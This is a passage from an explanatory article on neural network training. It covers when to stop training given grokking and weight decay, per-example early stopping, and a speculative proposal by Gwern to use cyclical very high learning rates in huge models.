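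Waiting five evaluations before stopping means waiting about 1,500 steps, which would be far too short for grokking. When weight decay drives the delay, its timescale, 1/(ηλ), is a better guide to how long to wait. A flat validation curve is a reason to stop only if no slow process is still moving the network toward a better solution.

Some networks learn the rule first and memorize later, so the best time to stop training is in between. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) measured this period in generative models trained on data that follow a parity rule. In its GPT models, a weight decay of 0.3 made the period longest because it delayed memorization more than rule learning. At 1 or above, both rule learning and memorization slowed down and the period became shorter. In a small image-generating transformer, even a weight decay of 0.01 kept the model from learning the rule within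 the training budget. The right weight decay therefore has to be found by testing the model in question.

Stopping can also apply to individual examples. *Instance-dependent Early Stopping* (2025) stops training on an example once its loss changes at a steady rate. Flooding, by contrast, would keep pushing that example's loss back up. Stopping saves computation and avoids overfitting to examples the network has already learned, but it also removes their contribution to SGD's noise. If that noise is what simplifies a network, the two methods should differ in how much the network retains of its initialization. An experiment could test this by varying the scale of the initial weights.

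### A proposal for very high rates

Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* takes the case for high learning rates to an extreme. It suggests that language models memorize too efficiently and settle at the nearest solution that lowers the loss. It proposes instead training a model with more than 10 trillion weights, perhaps 100 trillion, on around 100 million words of diverse, carefully filtered text. The learning rate would repeatedly rise to very high values, to throw the network out of memorized solutions, and then fall to let it settle into better ones.

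No experiment directly supports this conjecture, and Gwern rates it "unlikely". Studies of grokking and cyclical learning rates in small networks inspired it, but Gwern knew of essentially no research on cyclical rates in large language models. The 2026 results on analogies also show that high rates can prevent generalization, although those experiments did not test a cycle that returns to low rates.

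Gwern proposes starting with arithmetic and testing only on the hardest problems. A successful schedule would make errors on these problems fall faster as models and data grow, even if the network did worse on easy ones at first. Researchers could then look inside the network for a general method of calculation. For images, the sign of success would be a small network that resists deliberately misleading inputs and also classifies ordinary pictures well.
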